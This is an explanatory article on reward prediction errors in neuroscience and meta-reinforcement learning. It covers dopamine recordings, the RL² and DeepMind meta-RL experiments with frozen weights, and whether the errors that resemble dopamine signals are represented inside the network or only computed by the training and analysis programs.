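# Reward prediction errors in the activations of meta-reinforcement-learning networks

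## Reward prediction errors and learning without weight changes

A reward prediction error (RPE) is the difference between the reward a learner receives, or now expects, and the reward it previously expected. The idea grew out of psychologists' experiments on animal learning and later became central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards instead of correct answers. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have also used it to explain the activity of brain cells that release dopamine.

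In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), a newer use of the same methods, researchers use reward to train an artificial neural network on many related tasks until it can learn a new task of the same kind while its connections stay fixed. Some have reported signals in this setting that resemble the dopamine cells' RPE. It is less clear whether such an error exists in the network itself, or only in the training program and the researchers' analysis.

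### Reward, value and the error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) defines reward operationally as the positive value a creature assigns to an object, an action or a bodily state. The same drop of juice can be worth more to a thirsty monkey than to one that isn't thirsty. For an artificial system, the designer chooses a number to represent success, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it.

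Value looks further ahead. The value of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the value of the current state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of γ. Agents may care more about sooner rewards. The task may have a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending or changing at each step. Or γ may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy, which is consistent with the common practice of evaluating trained agents without discounting.

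A learner that only has estimates of value needs some way to find out how wrong they are. It could wait until all the rewards are in and add them up, but then it would have to remember every earlier prediction in order to correct it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, avoids the wait. If the value estimates are right, they must agree with each other from one step to the next: the value of the present situation must equal the reward expected now plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Any mismatch is an error, and the learner can calculate it one step later:

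δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received, V(next) is the estimated value of the situation the learner has just reached, and V(now) is the estimated value of the situation it has just left. The quantity δ is the RPE, also called the TD error.

Suppose a lever sometimes delivers one unit of juice, and a learner values a pull at 0.6. The trial ends with the outcome, so V(next) is 0. If the juice comes, δ = 1 + 0 − 0.6 = +0.4. If the next pull yields nothing and the learner has not yet revised its estimate, δ = 0 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. If the lever delivers juice on six pulls in ten, the estimate of 0.6 is exactly right and the errors average to zero (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0), even though every pull produces an error. Schultz and colleagues therefore count predictions as correct once the *average* error is zero.

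An error can also occur when no reward arrives. Suppose a learner expects nothing until a light comes on to show that the lever is live. Then r = 0, V(now) = 0 and V(next) = 0.6, so with no discounting δ = +0.6. A cue that predicts reward thus produces a positive error, just as a reward would, and when the reward does come, the learner has already taken most of it into account.

The learner updates its estimate by adding a fraction of the error δ. This fraction is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, an error of +0.4 moves the estimate from 0.6 to 0.64.

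### What dopamine neurons do

The psychological evidence that errors drive learning came first. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue with it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although it came just before the outcome every time. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) treats it as the result that ruled out closeness in time alone as the basis of learning. On this account, the first cue already predicted the outcome, so no error remained to drive learning about the second.

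Schultz and colleagues connected this to single cells in the brains of alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons in the midbrain fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst just after the light instead and no longer responded to the juice, which was now fully expected. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting level at the moment the juice was due. No signal marked that moment, which came more than a second after the light, so the prediction must have included a time as well as an amount.

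Like δ, the firing rises above baseline when an outcome is better than expected, stays at baseline when it is as expected, and falls below baseline when it is worse. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons responded this way. The signal is also a single quantity. A piece of apple and a drop of juice set off much the same burst, so a burst carries information about how much better than expected the outcome was, but very little about what the outcome was.

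Dopamine neurons can change their firing rate more in response to positive errors than negative ones. According to the review *Updating dopamine reward signals*, they fire three to five impulses a second at rest, and a positive error can triple that rate, while a negative error can at most stop them from firing. The review nonetheless argues that this pause is a strong signal, because almost all dopamine neurons pause together.

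On the standard theory, the dopamine signal works by changing synapses, the connections between neurons. In the model that Schultz and colleagues used, each feature of a cue has an adjustable weight, and the prediction is the weighted sum of whichever features are present. After a trial, each weight changes in proportion to its feature's activity multiplied by δ, summed over the trial. Connections that were active when things went better than expected grow stronger, and those active when things went worse grow weaker. Schultz and colleagues listed what a nervous system would need in order to do this:

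- a measure of reward
- a signal for the change in predicted reward, γV(next) − V(now)
- a place where the two add together
- a route that delivers the sum to the areas making the prediction, so that it can control how their connections change

If a brain had everything on this list except the delivery route, it would contain a quantity equal to the reward prediction error but would not learn from it.

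Later experiments tested the causal claim directly. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics, a technique for switching genetically modified neurons on with light, to excite rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about the blocked cue, which they normally would not have done. Other groups found that briefly inhibiting the neurons acts like a negative prediction error. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reports that applying dopamine changes the strength of synaptic connections in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives heavy dopamine input. Blocking dopamine receptors impairs such change in the striatum.

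Researchers still dispute how much the theory explains. Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic resemblance between dopamine signals and RPEs one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also list many findings it does not cover. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and the activity of many of them looks nothing like an RPE. In part of the striatum, dopamine release ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple formula predicts no rise. A small change in how the model scales closeness to the goal can account for these ramps. Dudhabhate and Costa see no similar fix for experiments in which dopamine supports learning without reward, since those experiments provide no error in value to learn from.

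Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, judge the original account "probably too simple". But the commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) interprets experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues as support for TD errors, if they are calculated from the animal's beliefs about the task. The RPE therefore seems to be a good description of much dopamine activity in simple reward tasks, but it is doubtful as a description of dopamine as a whole.

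### Weights and activations

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Each unit has an activation, a number that the network recomputes at every step. To do this, the network multiplies each activation reaching the unit by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. Weights are analogous to the strengths of synapses, and activations to the firing rates of neurons.

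Neural networks normally learn by changing their weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. Its network estimated the chance of winning from each position. The program calculated an RPE from what happened next and used it to adjust the weights through backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how each weight contributed to an error and which way to change it. After playing a great many games against itself, TD-Gammon could compete with top human players.

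A recurrent network has loops, so at each step its units receive both the current input and their own activations from the previous step. These activations can preserve information about past events, whereas many other networks pass activity only from input to output and keep nothing from one input to the next. The vector of activations that a recurrent network carries forward is its hidden state.

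Loops make a second kind of adaptation possible, and a single unit is enough to show it. Let the unit's activation h stand for the value of pulling the lever. Give the unit two connections whose weights never change: 0.9 from its own previous activation, and 0.1 from an input equal to the latest reward. To keep the arithmetic plain, leave out the curve. After each pull,

h(new) = 0.9 × h(old) + 0.1 × r

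If h starts at 0.6, a reward of 1 raises it to 0.64, and a reward of 0 on the next pull lowers it to 0.576. If the lever stopped giving rewards, h would fall towards zero. The estimate tracks the lever's rewards without any change to either weight.

Changes to the weights last until further training alters them, but changes to the hidden state are lost when the network stops running or when experimenters reset the state, which they usually do at the start of a new task.

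A person chose the weights 0.9 and 0.1 in this example. In meta-RL, training by reward finds the weights, and the resulting adaptation can be much richer than a running average. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), with colleagues at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks on families of tasks, froze the weights, and found that the networks still learned new tasks from the same families. They describe this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. The slow outer loop changes the weights, and the fast inner loop runs entirely in the activations.

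### Whose error is it?

In the outer loop, the error is computed outside the network. A separate training program calculates δ by comparing the network's value estimate with the rewards that follow, uses δ to adjust the weights, and then discards it. Unless the designer also feeds δ to the network as an input, it affects the network only through these weight changes, so once the weights are frozen, deleting the code that calculates δ would not change the network's behavior.

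The inner loop, in which the network learns from reward without help from the training program, is harder to interpret. The textbook account explains learning from reward by prediction errors, but the single unit above shows that a network can learn this way without any activation that represents the error. The unit's update rule is equivalent to h(old) + 0.1 × (r − h(old)), which is learning from a prediction error at a rate of 0.1. Yet the unit only ever holds h, and no activation in the system takes the value r − h. A trained network might work in this way, or some of its activity might carry the error, with later steps depending on it.

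A *computed error* is one that the training program or an outside observer calculates but the running network does not use. A *represented error* is one that the running system carries in its own state and uses as an error in later processing, for instance by raising an estimate when the error is positive and lowering it when the error is negative. The second definition has a counterpart in the philosophy of mind. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which the brain's prediction error signal indicates that another of the brain's states, a stored estimate of expected reward, is inaccurate.

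The difference between represented and computed errors matters to anyone who links prediction error to valence, the positive or negative quality of states such as pleasure and displeasure. Schultz makes this link when he suggests that well-being comes from reward that improves on the current state, though he allows that everyday happiness may also draw on brain systems that do not code errors. If errors of the right kind were enough for pleasure or displeasure, a network that represents an error would be a candidate for having them, but a network whose only errors were computed ones would not be a candidate on that basis.

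## How slow training by reward produces a fast learner

Two research groups described this kind of training in late 2016. At DeepMind, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. At UC Berkeley and OpenAI, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, set out to have one reinforcement learning algorithm learn another, which is where the name RL² comes from. In 2018 Wang and colleagues used the DeepMind version as a model of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and choice.

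### The outer loop

In the DeepMind version, training goes round the following loop many thousands of times:

1. The training program draws a task at random from a family of tasks and resets the network's hidden state.
2. At each step, the network receives the current observation, the action it took on the previous step and the reward that followed.
3. From these inputs and its old hidden state, the network computes a new hidden state, a probability for each available action, and a value output. The program picks an action according to the probabilities, and the task returns a reward.
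4. The hidden state carries over to the next step, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. At the end of the episode, or after a set number of steps, the program uses the record of rewards and values to adjust the weights.

An *episode* here is the whole time spent on one task, and a *trial* is one choice within it. (Duan and colleagues use "trial" for all the time spent on one task and "episode" for each attempt at it.)

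What the network learns depends on the family of tasks it trains on. If it trained on a single pair of levers, its weights could encode a fixed preference for the better one. When the better lever changes from episode to episode, the network can beat chance only by using the rewards it has already received in the current episode, and it can store them only in its hidden state.

In RL² the network also receives a flag that marks the end of each attempt, and its hidden state carries over between attempts until the task changes. Duan and colleagues trained it to maximize total reward over all its attempts at a task. In one experiment, the network searched the same maze several times for a hidden target. A thorough search on the first attempt takes time but shortens every later one, so exploring early can increase the total reward. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026)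 likewise describes exploration in RL² as implicit in the objective, with no separate exploration rule.

### Where δ enters

The DeepMind group adjusted the weights with a standard method called advantage actor-critic. The "actor" is the policy, written π, which gives the probability of each action. The "critic" is the value output V. The program first adds up the discounted rewards that followed a given step, for up to k steps, and finishes the sum with the network's own estimate of what comes after:

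R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(k steps later)

It then subtracts the value the network gave at the time:

δ = R − V(now)

With k = 1 this is the one-step RPE. Larger values of k compare the estimate with a longer run of actual rewards. The program then changes the weights in proportion to a sum of three terms:

δ × ∇log π(action taken) + βᵥ × δ × ∇V(now) + βₑ × ∇H

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to increase the quantity after it. The first term makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the value output predicted, and less likely if it was worse. The middle term moves the value output towards R. The last term contains H, the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its choices are. This term stops the network from settling on one action too early in training. The constants βᵥ and βₑ set how much the value and entropy terms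 count.

Each training step is tiny. Suppose the network gives two levers equal probability, pulls the left one and gets an error of +0.4. A softmax function turns each lever's score into a probability, and the policy term pushes the left lever's score up by 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 times the learning rate. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 0.0007 in most of their 2018 simulations, so the score would rise by 0.00014 if the program could adjust it directly.

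In this standard setup, the training program uses the reward to calculate δ, and the network receives the reward as an input on the next step. Only the program uses δ, though in one of the 2018 dopamine simulations the researchers also fed δ to the part of the model that chooses actions.

The program computes the gradients by backpropagation through time, which treats the network's successive steps as one long chain of computation. A good choice on trial 20 may have depended on a hidden state that still held the outcome of trial 1. Working back along the chain, the program finds the weights that stored that outcome and strengthens them, so training on reward errors can also change what the network remembers.

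The policy and value outputs usually share every layer except the last, so δ shapes a single hidden state that must support both. But a network can learn fast without a shared value output. Duan and colleagues trained with a different algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, which limits how far each update can shift the policy. Their acting network output only action probabilities, and a separate recurrent network estimated value during training.

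### Gates

The DeepMind networks used long short-term memory (LSTM) units. In a plain recurrent network, the weights must be tuned very precisely just to copy a number unchanged from one step to the next. An LSTM unit has a cell, c, which keeps its contents by default, and three gates, each with a value between 0 and 1:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

h = o × tanh(c(new))

Here g is the candidate for new content, which the unit computes from the current inputs and the previous hidden activations. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, the input gate i sets how much of g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. Tanh maps its input to a value between −1 and 1.

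With f fixed at 0.9, i fixed at 0.1 and g equal to the latest reward, the cell computes the same running average as the single unit described earlier. But an LSTM's gate values depend on the current inputs and the previous hidden activations, so the speed at which the network learns can change at every step while the weights stay the same. If both gates moved to 0.5, one missed reward would lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3, compared with 0.54 under the original settings.

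Duan and colleagues used gated recurrent units, which are simpler than LSTMs. Wang and colleagues note that meta-RL depends on recurrence, not on any particular kind of gate.

### Two levers, frozen weights

The simplest test is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, so the player has to divide its pulls between finding the best arm and using what it has learned. In 2016, Wang and colleagues used two arms with independent payoff probabilities, redrawn for each 100-trial episode. They trained the network for 20,000 episodes, set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new episodes.

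They scored it by cumulative regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm. If the arms pay out with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each wrong pull adds 0.5, so ten wrong pulls give a regret of 5. They compared it with three hand-designed bandit algorithms. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, and the bonus shrinks as that arm is pulled more often. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Gittins indices rate each arm by a number that includes the value of information from further pulls, and they are optimal under standard assumptions.

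The frozen network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than Gittins indices. These results show the network at its best, because the published curves average the top five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, although the researchers picked those five on one half of the test episodes and reported results from the other half. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, so the fast learning depended on that signal.

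Other networks were trained on correlated arms, whose payoff probabilities always added to 1, so a win on the left arm was also evidence against the right arm. These networks found the better arm faster on correlated problems than a network trained on independent arms, and did about as well as Gittins indices. They did worse when the arms were independent. Training on easy problems (0.9 against 0.1) carried over well to harder ones, but training on hard problems (0.6 against 0.4) carried over poorly to other correlated problems.

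Another variant had eleven arms. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm had an expected reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for any other. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once, giving up 0.85 in expected reward, and then received 5 on each of the four remaining pulls. UCB and Thompson sampling can't use this information because they treat each arm separately.

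Duan and colleagues tested more arms and longer episodes. The table gives average total reward over 1,000 problems for three of their nine settings:

| Setting | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

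The trained network matched the best human-designed algorithms over 100 pulls but fell behind with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate choices made with Gittins indices, and it then performed as well as the Gittins method. The network could therefore implement a better learning algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

*RL3* (2023) points to a similar shortfall. It gave an RL²-style network extra inputs that estimated how much future reward each action would lead to in the current task. With these inputs, the network earned more reward in the long run, trained much faster and did better on tasks unlike those in its training. The original inputs already contained the information behind those estimates, so ordinary RL² training evidently hadn't made full use of it.

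### A learning rate that changes with the task

A fast learner also has to judge how quickly to discount old evidence. Recent results should count for much more when payoffs keep shifting than when they are steady. Timothy Behrens and colleagues had found that people adjust their learning rates in this way, and Wang and colleagues simulated the experiment in 2018.

In each test episode, the network chose between two arms for 200 trials. In some episodes, the payoff probabilities held steady for the first 100 trials and then swapped between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 trials. In others, the volatile half came first. The network received no signal indicating which half it was in. It had trained on 40,000 episodes with varying volatility, and its weights were frozen throughout the test.

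The researchers estimated the network's learning rate from its choices alone. They fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model, which changes a value estimate by the learning rate times the prediction error, to a sliding window of ten trials. The fitted rate was higher in volatile periods, as it is in people. It was also orders of magnitude higher than the outer loop's learning rate, which was 0.00005 in this simulation.

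The outer rate scales changes to thousands of weights, while the inner rate describes how far a single estimate moves after one outcome, so their exact ratio doesn't mean much. Still, the gap between them shows that the network didn't simply copy the training algorithm's learning rate into its activations.

These fits don't show that the network calculates a prediction error. The error is part of the Rescorla–Wagner model, which the analysts would have used whatever the network was computing. In a similar experiment in 2016, Wang and colleagues found that the model fitted better with an extra parameter for choices that estimated value didn't explain. They took this as a sign that the network's algorithm was not exactly Rescorla–Wagner. The network also had lower regret than a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best fixed rate, 0.5.

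### Learning from a single trial

In a bandit, the same arms come back in every episode and only the odds change. The psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a task with more to learn. Each monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. The objects swapped sides at random, and after six trials Harlow replaced them with a new pair. Early on, the monkeys were slow to learn which object in each pair hid the food. After long practice, they chose correctly from the second trial on, whether or not their first choice had been right.

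Wang and colleagues recreated this with photographs on a simulated screen. The network had to turn its view to a central cross and then to one of two pictures. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the right picture and −1 for choosing the wrong one. It saw the same pair for up to six trials. The tests used 1,000 photographs that had never appeared in training, so the weights couldn't encode which picture was right.

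The outer loop trained some networks to learn as Harlow's monkeys had, performing at chance on the first trial and almost perfectly afterwards. But only 14 of the 50 networks (28 per cent) reached maximum performance, and the published learning curves average only those 14. These networks needed thousands of episodes just to learn to handle the images, face the screen and fixate on the cross. In the 2016 version of the experiment, the success rate was 26 per cent for networks with one LSTM layer and 43 per cent for a stacked design.

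A control experiment gives the best evidence about what the successful networks had learned. The researchers kept the rewarded picture the same but replaced the unrewarded one on every trial, and performance did not change. If the network picks the wrong picture first, the next trial shows the picture it passed over, which it has never been rewarded for choosing, next to a new one. A learner that only updated the value of the picture it chose would have no reason to prefer either. To choose correctly, the network has to use its first failure as evidence that the other picture is the rewarded one.

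### Why the learned algorithm can differ from its trainer

The outer loop selects weights by how much reward they earn over an episode. It therefore tends to strengthen whatever learning procedure earns more reward on the training tasks, whether or not that procedure resembles actor-critic or another method.

The two loops also start with different information. Actor-critic has to work on almost any task, so its update rule contains no knowledge of levers or pictures. By the end of training, the network's weights can contain a lot of knowledge about one family of tasks, such as that the arms' payoffs add up to 1 or that one of two pictures is always right. The network then has far fewer possibilities to distinguish between when it sees a new outcome. The loops also explore differently. The outer loop makes the network's choices partly random, while the network trained on the eleven-armed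 bandit went straight to the informative arm.

Ideally, training produces the learner that does best on average across the family of tasks used in training. *Meta-learned models of cognition* builds a research program in psychology on the finding that meta-learning can construct such "Bayes-optimal" algorithms. Real training falls short of this ideal, as it did on bandit tasks with 50 arms and 500 pulls. A learner fitted to one family also does worse on others, which is why networks trained on correlated arms did badly on independent ones.

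### Was the learning spontaneous?

Wang and colleagues call meta-RL an emergent effect, and some readers have taken the results to show that learning algorithms arise spontaneously in trained networks. Critics answer that basic theory predicts all of these results. In a bandit, the player can't see which arm is better, so any good policy has to depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning, when it works, finds good policies, so a network trained on bandits should end up using past rewards if it receives them as input and can remember them. On this view, "learning" overstates what the network does, which is respond to what it has observed and mostly work out which of a familiar set of tasks it faces.

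Duan and colleagues wanted a learning algorithm and designed the inputs, the memory and the objective to get one. They describe the resulting agent as "forced to integrate all the information it has received". Learning with fixed weights was not new. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trace it back to work by Cotter and Conwell in 1990, and present their own method as an extension of one that Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2001. The 2001 method gave a recurrent network the correct answer to each question one step late, and Wang and colleagues replaced the answer with the reward.

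Nobody designed the particular learning procedure. No one wrote a rule for learning faster in volatile periods or for giving up immediate reward to consult the informative arm. Wang and colleagues mean this when they say that the result "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered", and the critics' argument does not refute it. The Harlow task also requires somewhat more than recognizing a familiar problem, because the pictures are new, even though the network has already encountered the rule that one of them is always rewarded.

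The critics' argument matters more for what we can infer about the network's inner workings from its behavior. If theory predicts that any successful training will produce good choices, then good choices are weak evidence of how the network makes them. For example, a learner might only count wins and losses. If it starts by assuming that every payoff probability is equally likely, its best estimate of an arm's payoff after w wins and l losses is (w + 1) / (w + l + 2). Two wins and a loss give 3/5, or 0.6, and another win raises the estimate to 4/6, or about 0.67. An observer can always describe such a change as a prediction error multiplied by a learning rate, here +0.4 times 1/6, even though the learner only added 1 to a count.

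## Where the simulated dopamine signals come from

An observer can also calculate prediction errors from a network's value output, whether or not the network uses them. Wang and colleagues did this for trained networks in two of their 2018 simulations, and found that the errors closely resembled signals from the dopamine systems of monkeys and people. The networks never received these errors, so the resemblance does not show that they had developed a dopamine-like error of their own. In another simulation, the researchers did send an error into a network, and altering it changed the network's choices.

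### A value the monkey has not experienced

One of the simulations models an experiment by Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *A Pallidus-Habenula-Dopamine Pathway Signals Inferred Stimulus Values*. A monkey looked at a spot in the middle of a screen until a target appeared on the left or right, then had to move its eyes to the target. For 24 trials, the monkey got 0.3 ml of apple juice for looking at targets on one side and nothing for targets on the other. Then the two sides swapped without a signal. The monkey had to look at the target even on the unrewarded side, because a trial was repeated after a mistake.

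The monkeys had done about 30,000 trials before the recordings, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn that the two sides always swap values together. After a swap, a single outcome reveals both new values. Suppose juice has been following the left target, and now the right target appears and juice arrives. The monkey has experienced the right target's new value, and it can infer that the left target no longer brings juice, even though it has not seen that target since the swap.

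This example of how the inference would appear in the RPE counts the juice as 1 and ignores discounting and the value of later trials. The two targets are equally likely, so before either appears the monkey should expect 0.5. While the left side is paying, the left target produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the right target 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. On the first trial after the swap, the right target appears (−0.5) and then juice arrives unexpectedly (1 + 0 − 0 = +1).

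Now compare two learners on the next trial, both of which learn as much as they can from one outcome. A learner that relies on experience alone has raised the right target's value to 1 and left the left target's value at 1. It therefore expects 1 before any target appears. A learner that infers the swap values the right target at 1 and the left at 0, and still expects 0.5. Their errors differ:

| Event on the next trial | Experience alone | Inference |
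|---|---|---|
| Left target appears | 0 | −0.5 |
| Left target then pays nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Right target appears | 0 | +0.5 |
| Right target then pays juice | 0 | 0 |

In the learner that infers, the response to the left target changes from +0.5 to −0.5, even though that target does not appear in between.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues looked for this change in 64 dopamine neurons. They measured how far the difference in firing between the two targets had moved from its old level to its new one, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). Suppose a group of neurons normally fires 10 more impulses a second for the rewarded target than for the other. Just after a swap, before any learning, the difference is −10. If it reaches +4 on the second trial, it has moved 14 of the 20 impulses a second needed for a complete reversal, a score of 0.7. They scored experienced and inferred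 values separately.

The dopamine neurons signaled both experienced and inferred values. Neurons in the lateral habenula, a major source of input to dopamine neurons, also signaled both, as did neurons in the globus pallidus that project to the habenula. The dopamine neurons may therefore receive inferred values from elsewhere instead of computing them. Animals whose neurons responded more strongly to experienced values than to inferred ones also learned faster from experience.

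### The same swap in a network

Wang and colleagues reduced each trial to four steps: a central cue, a left or right cue, a response and an outcome. A correct response earned 1 if the cue was the rewarded one and 0 otherwise, and an invalid response earned −1. Episodes lasted five trials, and the rewarded cue had a 50 per cent chance of changing at the start of each episode. The researchers trained a network for 100,000 episodes, froze its weights and ran it for 1,200 more.

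They then used the network's value outputs at successive steps to calculate δ = r + γV(next) − V(now) at the moment the left or right cue appeared. They did this for the first two trials of every test episode that began with a swap. On the second trial, the error had reversed even for the cue that had not appeared since the swap. In some monkeys, the response to inferred values was weaker than the response to experienced ones, a difference the network did not reproduce. Wang and colleagues point out that in habenula recordings from other animals doing the same task, the two responses were much more similar.

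Wang and colleagues write that they initialized the hidden state at the start of every episode, which is hard to reconcile with this result. A fresh hidden state would hold no information about which cue was rewarded in the previous episode, so the network would have no expectation to reverse. But they trained this network over windows of 200 steps, or ten episodes, which suggests that its hidden state carried over between episodes.

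The inferred-value effect can be traced more clearly to the network's value outputs. No reward arrives when the cue appears, so r is 0 and the error is the difference between two of these outputs, γV(next) − V(now). Any sensitivity to the swap must therefore come from them. Wang and colleagues likewise explain that training leads the network to encode how the task works, and that this information reaches the error through the value output.

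In this task, the cue determined the correct response, and a wrong response lost a point whichever cue was currently rewarded, so the best policy was always to follow the cue. The network needed to track which cue was rewarded only to predict rewards accurately, which its value output was also trained to do. The inference that appears in the calculated errors was therefore not necessary for the network's choices.

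### Common and uncommon transitions

In the other comparison, the network's choices did depend on what it inferred. Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) to separate two ways of learning from reward. *Model-free* learning stores values for situations and actions and adjusts them from experience. *Model-based* learning also uses knowledge of how actions lead to situations.

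In the original task, a person first chooses between two options, each of which leads with some probability to one of two second-stage states. The person then chooses again and may win a reward. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the essential difference between the two kinds of learner is that a model-free learner values the first-stage options based on whether a reward came, ignoring which transition led to it.

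Wang and colleagues used a simpler version with no second choice, which Miller and colleagues had designed for rats. Action A1 leads to state S1 on 80 per cent of trials, its *common* transition, and to state S2 on the other 20 per cent, its *uncommon* transition. Action A2 has the reverse probabilities. At any time, one state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. These two reward probabilities have a 2.5 per cent chance of switching at the start of each trial.

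Suppose a learner chooses A1, lands in S2 by an uncommon transition and gets a reward. A learner that simply links actions with rewards becomes more likely to repeat A1. A model-based learner becomes more likely to switch to A2, because the reward suggests that S2 is now the good state and A2 leads there more often.

The two kinds of learner also produce different prediction errors. Let a planner, a model-based algorithm that knows the task's probabilities, begin by thinking each state equally likely to be the good one. The reward in S2 makes the probability that S1 is good

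0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

and the 2.5 per cent chance of a switch before the next trial raises it to 0.1 × 0.975 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.12. The planner then works out the values:

- S1: 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.196
- S2: 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.804
- A1: 0.8 × 0.196 + 0.2 × 0.804 = 0.318
- A2: 0.2 × 0.196 + 0.8 × 0.804 = 0.682

It now chooses A2 but by chance lands in S1. With no reward yet and no discounting, its error is 0.196 − 0.682, or about −0.49. A model-free learner that started with all its values at 0.5 has had no new experience of A2 or S1. It still values both at 0.5, so landing in S1 produces no error.

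Wang and colleagues trained networks on this task for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials and froze the weights. The networks chose as a model-based learner would. To compare errors, the researchers ran one of eight trained networks for 30 episodes. They again calculated δ from its value outputs, and they ran a planner and a model-free algorithm on the same sequence of trials. Their planner, like the one in the example, used the true structure of the task and kept a running estimate of which state was good.

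The planner's errors explained 89 per cent of the variance in the errors calculated from the network (r² = 0.89). Some of this agreement was inevitable, because both errors include the same reward at the end of a trial. There is no reward yet when the network reaches S1 or S2, so agreement there must come from the values.

Model-based and model-free errors also tend to rise and fall together, so a network whose errors follow a planner's will look somewhat model-free as well. Wang and colleagues therefore removed from the model-free errors everything that the planner's errors could predict. The remainder accounted for less than a millionth of the variance in the network's errors (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷). They report very similar patterns in their other training runs.

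Daw and colleagues scanned participants' brains and found that blood-oxygen signals in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in proportions that matched the mixture in the participants' choices. The network reproduced only the model-based part of this result.

"Model-based" may also overstate how much the network looks ahead. A learner can do well in this task without working through the transition probabilities each time. It only has to recognize that a reward in S2 and a missing reward in S1 are both evidence for the same latent state, and learn which action suits that state. Ji-An and Mattar (2022) tested this in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* by fitting several families of learning algorithm to the choice probabilities of trained networks. Latent-state and model-based algorithms fitted best overall,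 but only the latent-state algorithms gave trial-by-trial probabilities consistent with the networks'. With more training, the networks moved closer to the latent-state solution.

This is consistent with the close match to the planner's errors, since Wang and colleagues' planner also tracked the latent state. It suggests that the networks became good at inferring which condition they were in, and that this made their values accurate.

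### Where the errors went

In both simulations, the network's value output did not feed into its action probabilities or its next inputs, so it had no effect on the network's behavior once the weights were frozen. An analysis program outside the network calculated the prediction error by subtracting one value output from another.

The errors that Wang and colleagues compared with dopamine also differed slightly from those that trained the network. The training program used rewards over windows of 100 to 300 steps, depending on the task, whereas the published comparisons use the one-step formula. The errors in those comparisons were therefore calculated separately, after training, to see what a dopamine neuron would signal if it had access to the network's values.

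That calculation was reasonable given what Wang and colleagues wanted to explain. In their theory, dopamine neurons lie outside the prefrontal network and slowly train its connections. Recordings had posed a problem for the standard account because the dopamine signal seemed to reflect knowledge that a simple model-free learner would not have. The simulations offer a solution, because a plain subtraction produces errors that reflect such knowledge if the values used in it do. The structured value estimate in δ emerged from training.

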